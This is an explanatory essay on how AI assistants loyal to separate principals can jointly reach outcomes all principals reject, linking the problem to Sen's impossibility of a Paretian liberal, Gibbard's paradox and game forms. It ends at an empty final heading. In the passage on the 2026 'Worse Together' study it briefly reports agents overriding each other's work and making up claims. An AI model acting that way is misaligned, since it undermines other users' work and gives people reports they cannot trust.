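# How agents that each follow their own principal's wishes can produce results all principals reject

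## How can loyal agents produce a result that every principal rejects?

Delegation means letting someone else decide or act on one's behalf. A homeowner leaves the sale of a house to an estate agent, a company leaves a lawsuit to its lawyers, and people now leave errands such as booking a table to AI systems. Economists call the person or organisation that delegates the *principal*, and whoever acts for the principal the *agent*. They typically study one principal with one agent, as *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) points out, and usually worry that the agent will not do what the principal wants.

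When several principals each have their own agent, what one agent does can matter to the other principals too. Every agent may then follow its principal's wishes exactly, and the principals may still end up with a result that they all like less than another they could have had. The economist Amartya Sen's 1970 theorem is the classic statement of a related conflict between personal rights and unanimous wishes.

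### The terms

A *delegated agent* is a person or an AI system that chooses actions for one principal. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind report, describes the AI kind as an artificial agent with a natural language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations.

An agent chooses an action, but its principal cares about the *outcome*, which is the state of affairs once every agent has acted. For example, uploading a beach photo is an action, while Ana's photos being online and Ben's not is an outcome. No single agent can guarantee that outcome, because one agent must post and another must hold back.

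A *preference ranking* orders outcomes from best to worst. A traveller may rank the direct flight first, the night train second and the flight with a long stopover last. The agent works from the principal's *stated preferences*, which are the ranking the principal supplies. These can differ from what the principal would want on reflection. For example, a traveller may ask for the cheapest ticket and then regret having to get up at four in the morning.

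A principal's *personal sphere* is the set of matters that the principal, or the principal's agent, may settle without asking anybody. For a tenant, this includes the colour of the bedroom walls. A *nosy preference* is a preference about what happens in someone else's personal sphere. A neighbour who wishes the tenant's walls were not orange has one, and so does a mother who wishes her grown son would stop smoking. Despite the name, many nosy preferences are kind or reasonable.

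An outcome is *Pareto-dominated* if every principal strictly prefers some feasible alternative. In an example from Gabriel and colleagues, Rita and Robert plan to eat together, and each has asked an assistant to find a restaurant. Rita loves Japanese food and Robert prefers Italian. Suppose the town has one sushi place and one pizzeria, and both friends care more about the company than the food. Dinner together at the sushi place disappoints Robert, but it is not Pareto-dominated, since Rita would lose from any change. If each assistant books its own principal's favourite and the two friends eat alone, the outcome is Pareto-dominated, because both would rather have shared either meal. A restaurant that served perfect sushi and perfect pizza would please them both, but it doesn't make the shared sushi dinner Pareto-dominated, because the town has no such restaurant.

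### Ana and Ben

Rita and Robert's assistants could avoid the lonely dinners by exchanging a message, because each does better by matching the other's choice. A message would not be enough in the next case.

Ana and Ben see whatever the other posts online. Each has an assistant that decides only whether to post its own principal's photos. Ana values having her own photos online at +1 and seeing Ben's at −2, and Ben likewise values his own at +1 and hers at −2. If nobody posts anything, both get 0. Each has described these preferences to their assistant completely and accurately.

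| | Ben's assistant posts | Ben's assistant does not post |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant posts** | Ana −1, Ben −1 | Ana +1, Ben −2 |
| **Ana's assistant does not post** | Ana −2, Ben +1 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

If Ben's assistant holds back, Ana's assistant gets her +1 by posting and 0 by holding back. If Ben's assistant posts, Ana's assistant gets her −1 by posting and −2 by holding back. Posting is better for Ana by 1 in either case, so her assistant does not need to guess what Ben's will do. The table is symmetric, so the same reasoning applies to Ben's assistant. Both assistants post, and Ana and Ben get −1 each. If neither assistant had posted, Ana and Ben would each have gotten 0.

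Of the four cells, the one where both post is the only Pareto-dominated one. The two lopsided cells may look unfair, but each of them is somebody's favourite, and nobody can improve on 0 for both. Two assistants that each pick the best available action for their own principal land in the single cell that both principals would agree to leave. (Game theorists will recognise the prisoner's dilemma.)

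Ana's assistant takes into account how much she dislikes Ben's photos, but this does not affect its choice, because she loses 2 from them whether or not it posts her own. Only Ben's assistant can prevent that loss, and it works for Ben. Each assistant, by posting, gains 1 for its own principal and takes 2 from the other person, whose ranking it does not serve.

The argument depends only on how Ana and Ben each rank the four outcomes, not on the exact numbers. Ana ranks "only mine" first, then "neither", then "both", then "only Ben's", and Ben has the same ranking with the names swapped. We don't have to know whether one unit of Ana's annoyance equals one unit of Ben's.

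Each person gains *g* from posting their own photos and loses *c* from seeing the other person's. Posting is the better choice for each of them if *g* is above zero, but when both post, both end up worse off than with nothing online if *c* is larger than *g*. In a bigger circle, a much smaller *c* can still leave everyone worse off. If *n* people all post and each dislikes everyone else's photos, each of them gets *g* − (*n* − 1)*c*. With ten people, a *g* of 1 and a *c* of 0.2, everyone ends up at −0.8.

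Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be almost the whole range of possible payoffs, even with two principals and two actions each. They measure the loss as the gap between the best average payoff the principals could have reached and the average they do reach, divided by the distance between everyone getting their personal best and everyone getting their personal worst. For Ana and Ben the gap is 1 (from 0 down to −1) and the distance is 3 (from +1 down to −2), so they lose a third of the range. If seeing the other's photos lowered each one's payoff by 9 instead of 2, they would lose 0.8 of the range, and if it lowered it by 99, they would lose 0.98. The agents in the proof have exactly their principals' preferences and always choose the best response to each other. They prove that such situations exist, but not how common they are.

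Each assistant in the example obeys its principal, makes no errors and deceives no one, and two human publicists would get the same result. Each assistant would still post even if it could read the other's instructions in full. Letting one go first would not help either, because Ana's assistant would post whether or not it saw Ben's post, and Ben's assistant would foresee this and have no reason to hold back.

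The example requires that each assistant control only its own principal's photos, that the nosy preferences be strong enough to outweigh the pleasure of posting, and that the assistants be unable to make a binding deal. Ana's assistant leaves her at −1, but its only other action would have left her worse off. If it could offer Ben's assistant a binding exchange, it would have a third action, but that would be a different situation and wouldn't change how we judge its behavior in this one. Gabriel and colleagues reach a similar view of collective action problems, where they think defection may look rational for an assistant aligned purely with its user.

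### One shared assistant or two separate ones

This problem is easy to confuse with one in which a single system serves several people at once. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, uses a notation that gives the number of humans first and the number of AI systems second. When several people share one system, the case is called multi/single delegation. Ana and Ben have an assistant each, so theirs is a case of multi/multi delegation.

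Suppose Ana and Ben shared one assistant that decided about both sets of photos. It would have to weigh their payoffs, say with a weight of *w* on Ana's and 1 − *w* on Ben's. Posting nothing scores 0, and posting both sets always scores −1. Posting only Ana's photos scores 3*w* − 2, which beats 0 only if her weight is above two thirds, and the same is true of Ben's photos and his weight. So the assistant posts only one person's photos if that person's weight is above two thirds, and otherwise posts nothing. Ana and Ben might disagree about *w*, and choosing it would require comparing her units with his, but no value of *w* makes the assistant post both sets, which is the result they both reject.

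In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study this weighing problem by looking for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning policies where no alternative would make one principal better off without making another worse off. They prove that when the principals start with different beliefs, fixed weights do not in general produce such a policy. The weight on each principal has to shift over time towards whoever's beliefs better predicted what the agent observes.

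Principals who cannot agree on how a shared agent should weigh their wishes may end up with separate agents. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines a couple who buy a domestic robot and have to settle whose commands it follows when the two disagree. If they cannot agree on a policy, buying one robot each may look more attractive, and the household then has what he calls "domestic disputes between domestic robots". Commercial incentives also favor separate agents because, as the *ARCHES* report argues, whoever builds a capable system has good reason to sell copies of it to many buyers.

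*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single AI coordinator with a team that has one agent per user. Both were given the same requests from several users, in 77 scenarios built around a shared resource such as a clinic calendar or a computing budget. The teams got worse group results in all four of the study's environments. When researchers' agents had to share an overnight budget and could message each other, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved on average 30% of the best attainable value, against 64% for a single coordinator running the same model.

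Ana and Ben's problem does not account for the whole gap. Many agents in the larger teams never acted, and Paliskara and colleagues also found agents that overrode each other's work or made up claims. The photo example is set up to exclude these failures. Their score for this environment is also a group total, so a low score does not mean that every user would have preferred the same alternative. Still, people who each bring their own agent to a shared resource seem to face both Ana and Ben's problem and these agent failures at once.

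### Why the question is practical now

Until recently, few people had an agent of any kind working for them day to day. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can book travel, fill in forms, make purchases and negotiate for its user (Meta, 2026). Muse is available in the United States and is free for most everyday uses. ChannelNews' *Meta's New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* cites a Reuters report of paid tiers at US$20 and US$100 a month. The Straits Times opinion piece *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* mentions two competitors, xAI's Grok Bot and the agent mode in ChatGPT, and says Google is reportedly working on something similar. When many people in one city send such agents after the same restaurant tables or concert tickets, one user's instructions affect what the others can get.

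The safeguards on these products mostly address a different risk, that the agent will make a mistake. According to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or buys something, although it completes some "low-risk" tasks without approval. The article also quotes Meta's concession that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". Asking for approval is a sensible guard against mistakes, but it wouldn't help Ana and Ben. If their assistants asked whether to post, both would say yes, for the same reason the assistants proposed it.

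Agents often won't have time to ask their principals what to do. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many people's assistants sharing an online service that slows down under heavy use. Each assistant can take as much as possible for its own user or hold back to keep the service fast. If too many take all they can, everyone waits. The assistants are anonymous and have no way to agree on limits. They also make decisions too quickly and too often for users to approve each one, so a user can realistically oversee only the general instruction.

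Something like this has already happened. Willis and colleagues cite AI companies' crawlers, programs that collect training data from websites, which competed to download from small code-hosting sites and accidentally took some of them offline. None of the crawlers' owners can use a site that is offline, so the result comes fairly close to one that every principal would reject. The example fits less well if some of the crawlers were badly built and sent far more requests than their owners had any use for, because error would then have caused part of the damage.

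## What did Sen prove about personal rights and unanimous wishes?

Ana and Ben lost out because two assistants made separate decisions. Sen proved that no rule for combining their wishes can guarantee both that each of them stays in charge of their own photos and that the result is never one they both reject. His theorem is about rules that turn many people's rankings into one ranking for society, so nobody in it takes any action. It covers every possible rule of this kind.

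Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the common complaint that majority voting lets the majority meddle in private matters. If you prefer pink walls to white ones, for example, society should let you have them, even if most people would like your walls to be white. Sen turned this idea into a very weak formal condition and found that it conflicts with the Pareto principle, which economists rarely question.

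### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem is that no social decision function satisfies unrestricted domain, the Pareto principle and minimal liberalism.

A *social decision function* takes one ranking from each person and returns a social ranking. These rankings order outcomes, which are complete descriptions of society. "Ana's walls are pink" is not an outcome, because it doesn't specify the colour of Ben's walls or anything else people might care about.

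The social ranking must always make a choice possible. In every set of available outcomes, at least one must be *best*, meaning that society ranks it at least as high as every other outcome in the set. Several outcomes may tie for best. Geist (2009) explains in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a set of lecture slides on Sen's paper, that when the number of outcomes is finite, this requires only that society can compare any two outcomes and that its strict preferences never run in a circle.

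*Unrestricted domain* means that the function returns an answer for every logically possible combination of rankings, even if some of the rankings are spiteful or strange. So a single combination with no acceptable answer is enough to rule a function out, even if it gives acceptable answers for all the others.

Under the *Pareto principle*, if everyone strictly prefers one outcome to another, society must too. This version of the principle does not apply if even one person is indifferent between the two.

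*Minimal liberalism* requires at least two people who are each decisive over at least one pair of outcomes. A person is decisive over a pair if society prefers whichever outcome she prefers, whatever anyone else wants. Sen requires two such people because a single one could be a dictator. The condition gives them very little. Even the freedom to choose a sleeping position covers a huge number of pairs, since everything else in the world can vary around it, but minimal liberalism guarantees each of the two people only one pair. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, states the theorem with a pair for every individual. Sen's version is stronger because it shows that the conflict arises even when only two people have any rights.

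### Prude and Lewd

In Sen's example there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and two people with opposite views of it. Prude thinks the book is indecent and wants nobody to read it. If somebody must, he would rather suffer through it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he likes the thought of Prude having to read it even more. From best to worst, they rank the outcomes like this:

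- Prude: no one reads, Prude reads, Lewd reads.
- Lewd: Prude reads, Lewd reads, no one reads.

Whether Prude reads the book or leaves it unread is up to Prude, so he is decisive over "Prude reads" and "no one reads". Lewd is likewise decisive over "Lewd reads" and "no one reads". The social ranking then follows in three steps:

1. Society ranks "no one reads" above "Prude reads", by minimal liberalism, because Prude does.
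2. Society ranks "Lewd reads" above "no one reads", by minimal liberalism, because Lewd does.
3. Society ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", by the Pareto principle, because both of them do.

These steps form a circle. Each of the three outcomes loses to another, so none is best, and unrestricted domain does not allow the function to send the two rankings back. Somebody has a complaint whatever society picks:

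| Society picks | Who objects | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| No one reads | Lewd | He would rather read it, and that is his decision |
| Prude reads | Prude | He would rather leave it unread, and that is his decision |
| Lewd reads | Both | Both prefer "Prude reads" |

The photo example from the previous section contains the same circle. Society ranks "only Ana's photos" above "neither", because Ana does and the photos are hers. It ranks "neither" above "both", because Ana and Ben agree on that. And it ranks "both" above "only Ana's photos", because Ben does and the added photos are his. So no social decision function could give Ana and Ben control of their own photos and respect their shared preference for an empty feed over one with both sets of photos.

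### When the two pairs have nothing in common

In the book example, both people's pairs include "no one reads". One might hope to avoid the conflict by giving people rights over matters that don't overlap. To see why this fails, suppose that person 1 is decisive over *x* and *y*, that person 2 is decisive over *z* and *w*, and that these are four different outcomes. Unrestricted domain lets us pick any rankings we like, so take these:

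- Person 1: *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*.
- Person 2: *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*.

Now there are four steps:

1. Society ranks *x* above *y*, by minimal liberalism, because person 1 does.
2. Society ranks *y* above *z*, by the Pareto principle, because both do.
3. Society ranks *z* above *w*, by minimal liberalism, because person 2 does.
4. Society ranks *w* above *x*, by the Pareto principle, because both do.

Once again every outcome loses to another one.

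Rankings like these could easily come up between two friends looking for a flat. Suppose Cleo and Dan have found two. In the north flat, Cleo may paint her bedroom pink, but the landlord bans pets. In the south flat, Dan may keep his snake in his bedroom, but the landlord bans painting. Cleo decides how to paint her bedroom, and Dan decides what to keep in his. Let *x* be the north flat with pink walls, *y* the north flat with white walls, *z* the south flat with the snake, and *w* the south flat without it.

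Cleo's first choice is the south flat without a snake, and her last is the south flat with one. Dan's first choice is the north flat with white walls, and his last is the north flat with pink walls. These are the same rankings as above. Suppose they settle on the north flat. Cleo paints her room pink, and both would now rather be in the south flat without a snake. If they move there, Dan brings in the snake, and both would rather be in the north flat with white walls. If they move back, Cleo paints her room pink again and the cycle repeats.

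In the only other possible arrangement, both people are decisive over the same pair, so society faces two contradictory orders if they disagree about it. The example can include any number of additional people who share person 2's ranking, because everyone still agrees on the unanimous steps. Adding more outcomes doesn't remove the problem either, because a social decision function needs a best outcome in every set, and the set of four still has none.

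The proof uses less than minimal liberalism provides. It relies on person 1 getting her way when she prefers *x* to *y*, but never when she prefers *y* to *x*. Geist therefore states the theorem with this one-directional right. Peter Gammie has checked Sen's original version with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each logical step. His proof in *Theory Sen* has seven cases because he treats the different ways two pairs can share an outcome separately.

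### How the theorem differs from Arrow's

Sen's result differs from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, though both assume unrestricted domain and the Pareto principle. Instead of giving anyone rights, Arrow required that there be no dictator, meaning no single person whose strict preferences society always adopts. He also required *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains as the requirement that society's comparison of two outcomes depend only on how individuals rank those two. Except in the simplest cases, no procedure meets all four conditions.

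Arrow's social ranking also has to be *transitive*. If society ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, then it must rank *x* at least as high as *z*. Sen requires only that every set have a best outcome, and this weaker condition can be met together with all of Arrow's others. Gammie proves this with a rule under which society prefers *x* to *y* if somebody does and nobody prefers *y* to *x*, and otherwise declares a tie.

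Under this rule, society prefers "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", since both men do. They disagree about how each of these compares with "no one reads", so society ranks each as tied with it. This ranking is not transitive, because the two options that tie with "no one reads" do not tie with each other. Society can still choose, since "Prude reads" and "no one reads" are both best.

The rule avoids Arrow's problem but does not solve Sen's. Lewd prefers reading the book to leaving it unread, but the rule ranks the two as tied because Prude objects. Any one person's objection blocks anyone else's preference, so nobody is decisive over anything.

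Giving up independence doesn't help either. The Borda count gives an outcome one point for every outcome that a person ranks below it, so its comparison of two outcomes can depend on where people rank a third. For Prude and Lewd, it gives 3 points to "Prude reads", 2 to "no one reads" and 1 to "Lewd reads". "Prude reads" wins, so Prude has to read a book that he had the right to leave closed. Independence limits how a rule's results can differ between two sets of rankings, and Sen's proof never makes such a comparison. Minimal liberalism does include a limited form of independence, since only the decisive person's ranking of her pair counts, but for all other pairs the rule can use anything in the rankings.

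One could try to avoid the problem by dropping Sen's weak demand on the social ranking and specifying only what society chooses from each set of outcomes. Geist gives an example that fits Prude and Lewd. Society follows the three steps above whenever only two outcomes are available, and it picks "Prude reads" when all three are. All the conditions hold, but only because they apply to pairs and do not restrict choices from larger sets. Prude can refuse the book when the alternative is that nobody reads it, but he loses this right as soon as Lwed could read it too. Geist calls this "cheating". He then rewrites the conditions so that society may never choose an outcome when everyone, or the person decisive over the pair, prefers another available one. When all three outcomes are available, the new conditions rule out all of them.

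### The 1971 exchange

The *Journal of Political Economy*, which had published Sen's paper, printed two criticisms of it the following year. Hillinger and Lapham accepted the proof but denied that Sen's condition had much to do with liberalism. They argued that there is no general presumption in favour of letting a person choose when that person's choices affect the welfare of others. Prude is upset when Lewd reads the book, so on their view liberalism gives Lewd no right to read it.

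Sen (1971), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply*, answered that a liberalism of this kind requires nothing that the Pareto principle doesn't already require. It protects what a person does only as long as nobody minds, so it offers nothing to minorities or anyone who wants privacy. Sen called it an "empty box". His claim is strictly true only if the Pareto principle is made stronger than the one in his theorem, so that one person's preference is enough when everyone else is indifferent. But his main point doesn't depend on this, because people need a right to read a book, wear a dress or express an opinion mostly when someone else wants to stop them.

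Hillinger and Lapham are right that some effects on other people should limit what a person may do. A neighbour who plays the drums at three in the morning can't defend himself by calling it a private matter. But John Stuart Mill drew the line differently. As Green explains in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019), Mill thought that people should be free to do as they please unless they damage the interests of others, and that a person's interests are distinct from that person's preferences. The drummer damages his neighbours' interest in sleep. Lewd, reading quietly at home, frustrates a preference of Prude's but probably doesn't damage any interest. Lewd therefore still has a real right under Mill's principle, and Sen's problem remains.

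Minimal liberalism leaves open which pairs of options the two people control, so a critic can't reject it just by arguing that books or bedroom walls aren't personal matters. The critic has to argue that no two people should each have the final word on even one thing.

In *The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971), Yew-Kwang Ng objected that rankings leave out how strongly people feel. He argued that we could solve the paradox if we could measure the strength of preferences and compare it between people. He conceded that this is hard, and for that reason he saw liberalism as a partial solution. How you sleep normally matters much more to you than to anyone else, so letting you decide will usually give the same result as a proper measurement would.

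Sen's reply dealt only with Hillinger and Lapham, but an example with invented numbers shows how Ng's proposal would work. Suppose Prude's satisfaction is 10 if no one reads the book, 4 if he reads it and 0 if Lewd does. Lewd's is 10 if Prude reads it, 8 if he reads it himself and 0 if no one does. "Prude reads" has the highest total, 14, so Prude must read the book. If Prude hated the book so much that leaving it unread was worth 20 to him, "no one reads" would have the highest total, and Lewd could not read it. "Lewd reads" can never win, because both men get more from "Prude reads".

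Adding up satisfaction therefore always gives a best outcome and never one that both men reject, but it overrules one of them about his own reading. Ng can accept this because he thinks rights mainly make up for missing information. Anyone who thinks Lewd's reading is Lewd's business, however strongly Prude feels, will not see it as a solution. The proposal also depends on comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, which many economists reject. Ng later defended such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, drawing on Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice.

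The argument over the word "liberalism" continued for decades. Erasmo, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal*, compares the 1971 exchange with one from 1996 that included the economists James Buchanan and Dennis Mueller, and concludes that the critics in both found Sen's liberalism "illiberal". Sen had expected a dispute about definitions, and his original paper noted that its argument did not depend on whether people who accept his condition are best described as liberals. List argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* that the "republican" account of freedom defended by Philip Pettit leads to a version of the same paradox, because it is formally so close to Sen's condition.

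### Where a remedy could act

A remedy could change any of the three conditions. One could give up unrestricted domain and assume, or insist, that some combinations of rankings never arise. If Lewd simply wanted the book for himself and ranked "Lewd reads" first, "Prude reads" second and "no one reads" last, the two men would no longer agree on how to rank any two options. Society could then rank "Lewd reads" above "no one reads" and "no one reads" above "Prude reads", which would respect both men's rights. Geist finds such a restriction on rankings hard to justify, given how small and ordinary Sen's example is. For AI assistants, the restriction could mean refusing certain instructions about other people's affairs.

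Another option, which Sen himself favored, is to weaken the Pareto principle. Society would let Lewd read the book and disregard both men's preference that Prude read it instead, on the grounds that this preference is nosy. But a ranking does not include the reasons behind it. Prude may want to keep the book from Lewd out of nosiness, or he may be worried about how Lewd will behave after reading it. A rule that treats these two cases differently needs more information than any social decision function receives.

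The remaining option is to change the rights. Minimal liberalism requires society to follow Prude's preference about his own reading even when this works out badly for him. If both men insist on their rights, Lewd reads the book, which is Prude's worst outcome. If Prude could waive his right and read the book himself, he would get his second choice and Lewd his first. Allan Gibbard built a theory of rights around waivers of this kind, and Robert Nozick proposed that rights should limit the options society may choose from instead of helping to rank them.

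## Does the conflict survive when agents choose actions rather than rank outcomes?

Sen's theorem is about rules for ranking outcomes, but delegated agents choose actions. Prude's assistant decides whether to download the book for him, Lewd's assistant decides whether to download it for Lewd, and the two actions together determine the outcome. Nobody collects the principals' rankings or has to find a best outcome in every set of options. So the proof doesn't apply directly to such agents, and the conflict might not arise for them.

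The conflict survives in a different form. When people exercise their rights by acting, nobody has to overrule anybody else. But they can still end up with an outcome they all reject, and in some cases they never settle on one.

### Rights as permissions to act

Robert Nozick raised the objection behind this hope in 1974. He argued that Lewd's right to read a book is a permission to read it or not, and has nothing to do with where society ranks "Lewd reads". Peter Gärdenfors, Robert Sugden, and the trio of Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura later developed slightly different versions of the idea. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, call it the procedural approach. It describes which actions the rules allow each person and what results from each combination of actions, without including preferences.

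The usual tool for modelling agents that choose actions is a *game form*, which lists the players, the actions open to each, and the outcome of every combination of actions. Adding the players' preferences makes it a game.

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura used an example about shirts to argue that Sen's account of rights is wrong. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, retell it. Two people, whom we can call Mia and Leo, each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each may wear whichever they like. Mia would like to match Leo, and Leo would like to look different from Mia. From best to worst, they rank the outcomes like this:

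- Mia: both in white, both in blue, only Leo in blue, only Mia in blue.
- Leo: only Leo in blue, only Mia in blue, both in white, both in blue.

Mia and Leo dress at the same time, and neither knows anything about the other's tastes. Suppose each picks the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad. Mia's worst possible result is her third choice if she wears white and her last if she wears blue. The same is true for Leo, so both wear white. Leo would rather have been the only one in blue. If he is decisive over that pair of outcomes in Sen's sense, the outcome violates his right to choose his shirt. But he chose the shirt himself and nobody interfered, so it is hard to see what right anyone violated.

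Now suppose that both are optimists, so each picks the shirt whose best possible result is better. Mia still wears white, but Leo wears blue. The outcome is different even though their rankings are the same as before. A social decision function cannot do this, because it must give the same answer for the same rankings. With delegated agents, the outcome depends on how the agents make decisions as well as on what their principals want. Two assistants from different companies could receive identical instructions and pick different shirts.

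Pattanaik and Xu find that Sen's condition fits the shirt example much better if it applies only when the two outcomes in the pair are the only ones available. If Mia's blue shirt is in the wash and Leo knows it, he will get whichever of the two remaining outcomes he prefers. This restricted condition is roughly what we should expect of somebody who controls one shirt. Geist called a similar restriction to pairs "cheating", and it does look like an evasion when a planner picks one outcome out of three.

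Sen was not persuaded that game forms avoid his question. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, quote his 1992 reply: "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'." Somebody still has to decide which actions to permit, and Sen thought the link to his own approach would reappear in the reasons for that decision. Suzumura and Yoshihara give an example in which the decision changes the outcome. A smoker and a non-smoker share a train compartment. The railway can let the smoker smoke freely, in which case the non-smoker's only defence is to leave, or it can require the non-smoker's consent. Both rules are game forms, but with the preferences the paper assumes, the smoker lights up and the non-smoker leaves under the first, and nobody smokes under the second.

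Pattanaik and Xu also doubt that a list of permitted actions can capture every right. An employer may be free to dismiss a worker, but not because of the worker's religion. Dismissal is the same action whatever the motive, so a game form that leaves out motives can't represent the difference. This is a problem for the general theory, but it doesn't much affect the examples here, in which nobody punishes anybody for a choice.

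### Prude and Lewd with a copy each

To treat Sen's example as a game, we have to give Prude and Lewd each a copy of the book. In the original, as *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out, they do not choose independently, because at most one of them can read it. Pattanaik and Xu say that with a single copy this is an allocation problem, in which a planner has to assign one object to one of several people. With two copies, each man can decide for himself, and there is a fourth outcome in which both read.

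Sen's rankings don't include this outcome, so we have to add it. The natural place for "both read" is last for Prude and first for Lewd. The order of the other three outcomes is the same as in Sen's example:

- Prude: no one reads, only Prude reads, only Lewd reads, both read.
- Lewd: both read, only Prude reads, only Lewd reads, no one reads.

| | Lewd reads | Lewd does not read |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads** | Prude's 4th choice, Lewd's 1st | Prude's 2nd choice, Lewd's 2nd |
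| **Prude does not read** | Prude's 3rd choice, Lewd's 3rd | Prude's 1st choice, Lewd's 4th |

Prude's assistant leaves his copy of the book closed whatever Lewd's assistant does. If Lewd reads, Prude gets his third choice by leaving his copy closed and his last by opening it. If Lewd doesn't read, Prude gets his first choice by leaving it closed and his second by opening it. Game theorists call an action *dominant* when it is best whatever the other side does. Reading is dominant for Lewd, who gets his first choice instead of his second if Prude reads, and his third instead of his last if Prude doesn't.

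As a result, only Lewd reads. Both men rank this third and would prefer their second choice, that only Prude read. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like Ana and Ben's, but the cooperative actions are less obvious. To cooperate, Prude would have to read a book he finds indecent, and Lewd would have to leave his favourite book unread.

Each man cares more about whether the other reads than whether he reads himself. Prude's two best outcomes are those in which Lewd doesn't read, and Lewd's two best are those in which Prude does. But each can choose only whether he himself reads.

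In this version, each man did what he liked with his own copy, so nobody can complain that society ignored his rights, but the outcome violates the Pareto principle. Treating rights as permissions therefore leaves Sen's conflict in place and gives rights priority over the Pareto principle in advance. Suzumura and Yoshihara say explicitly that the game-form accounts are not meant to resolve the conflict.

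### When the conflict is not a prisoner's dilemma

If two people have two actions each, no ties in their rankings, and a dominant action each, the conflict must be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both take their dominant actions and the outcome is Pareto-dominated by another. One person switching alone can't produce the better outcome, because switching away from a dominant action makes that person worse off. So the better outcome must be the one in which both switch. From best to worst, each person then ranks the outcomes as being the only one to take the dominant action, neither taking it, both taking it, and being the only one who doesn't.

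Small changes to the rankings break this pattern. Suppose Lewd likes the idea of Prude reading alone so much that he ranks "only Prude reads" first and "both read" second. Reading is no longer dominant for him, because he would rather not read if Prude does. But not reading is still dominant for Prude, so Lewd's best response is to read. Only Lewd reads, as before, and both men still prefer that only Prude read. The conflict survives without a prisoner's dilemma, although Lewd's assistant now has to predict what Prude's assistant will do.

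Suppose instead that Lewd has his earlier ranking, and that Prude would want to know what is in the book if Lewd were reading it, perhaps to argue with him. Prude now ranks "both read" third and "only Lewd reads" last. Lewd reads whatever Prude does, so Prude reads too. "Both read" is Lewd's first choice, so no other outcome could be better for both principals, and they would not both reject this one.

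This last change doesn't alter the order of Sen's three original outcomes, so they still form a circle. A social decision function fails because it must find a best outcome in every set, including the set of those three. The two assistants never choose from only those three, since "both read" is always possible when each man has a copy. A circle in the rankings is therefore not enough to tell us whether separate agents will do badly. We also need to know which actions they have and how their principals rank all the outcomes those actions could produce.

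The conflict can also arise when only one agent has anything to decide. In the flat example from the previous section, only Cleo has a choice to make in the north flat, and only Dan has one in the south flat. Whichever flat they rent, that choice leads to a result that is Pareto-dominated by one available in the other flat, and the other agent has no choice there that could help. They lack a way for Dan to promise, before they sign the lease, that the snake will stay away, or for Cleo to make a similar promise about the walls.

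### Gibbard's paradox

Mia and Leo face a different problem if their assistants can see each other's choice of shirt and change their own. Suppose Mia and Leo both start in white.

1. Leo wants to look different, so his assistant switches him to blue.
2. Mia wants to match, so her assistant switches her to blue.
3. Leo's assistant switches him back to white.
4. Mia's assistant switches her back to white, and they are where they started.

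Each switch relies only on one person's right to choose their own shirt, and in each of the four outcomes somebody has both a reason and a right to switch. Allan Gibbard found this problem in 1974. It differs from Sen's because it doesn't involve the Pareto principle. If each person is decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in that person's shirt, the rights alone are enough to produce a cycle. Minimal liberalism avoids this by making each person decisive over only one pair, but it is odd for someone's right to choose a shirt to apply only when the other person is wearing white.

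A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which nobody can do better by changing only their own action. Mia and Leo have no such combination unless their assistants choose at random. Game theorists call this game "matching pennies". It could also arise in business, if a budget brand's agent copies the market leader's web design and the leader's agent changes the design whenever the copy gets close.

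Different rules for choosing shirts would not help if they gave Mia and Leo the same powers. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, proves that there is no equilibrium in any game form in which each person can guarantee the colour of their own shirt but can't guarantee a match or a mismatch. If Mia and Leo matched, Leo would rather switch to an action that leads to a mismatch, and he always has one because Mia can't force a match. If they didn't match, Mia would rather switch to an action that leads to a match, and she always has one because Leo can't force a mismatch.

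If Leo dressed second, after seeing Mia's shirt, the circle would end because he could always pick the other colour. But he would then control whether they match, which is more than a right to choose his own shirt. Peleg makes the same point about a second mover who wants to match.

Peleg does not consider the shirts a paradox by the standards of game theory, because the players can choose at random. If Mia and Leo cared only about whether they matched, each could toss a fair coin. They would match half the time, and neither could improve the odds by doing anything else. This works if both must wear the shirts chosen by the coins all day, because one of them would like to change after seeing the result. A human might not bother to go home for another shirt, but a software agent that can change a setting in a second has no reason to keep a random choice it dislikes.

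Under the rankings above, the switching is also bad for both Mia and Leo. Both prefer "both in white" to "both in blue", and both prefer "only Leo in blue" to "only Mia in blue". Two of the four outcomes are therefore Pareto-dominated, and if the assistants switch at a steady pace, their principals spend half the time in outcomes that both reject. The assistants never settle, unlike agents in the prisoner's dilemma, who settle at once on a bad outcome.

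### How common are game forms with this problem?

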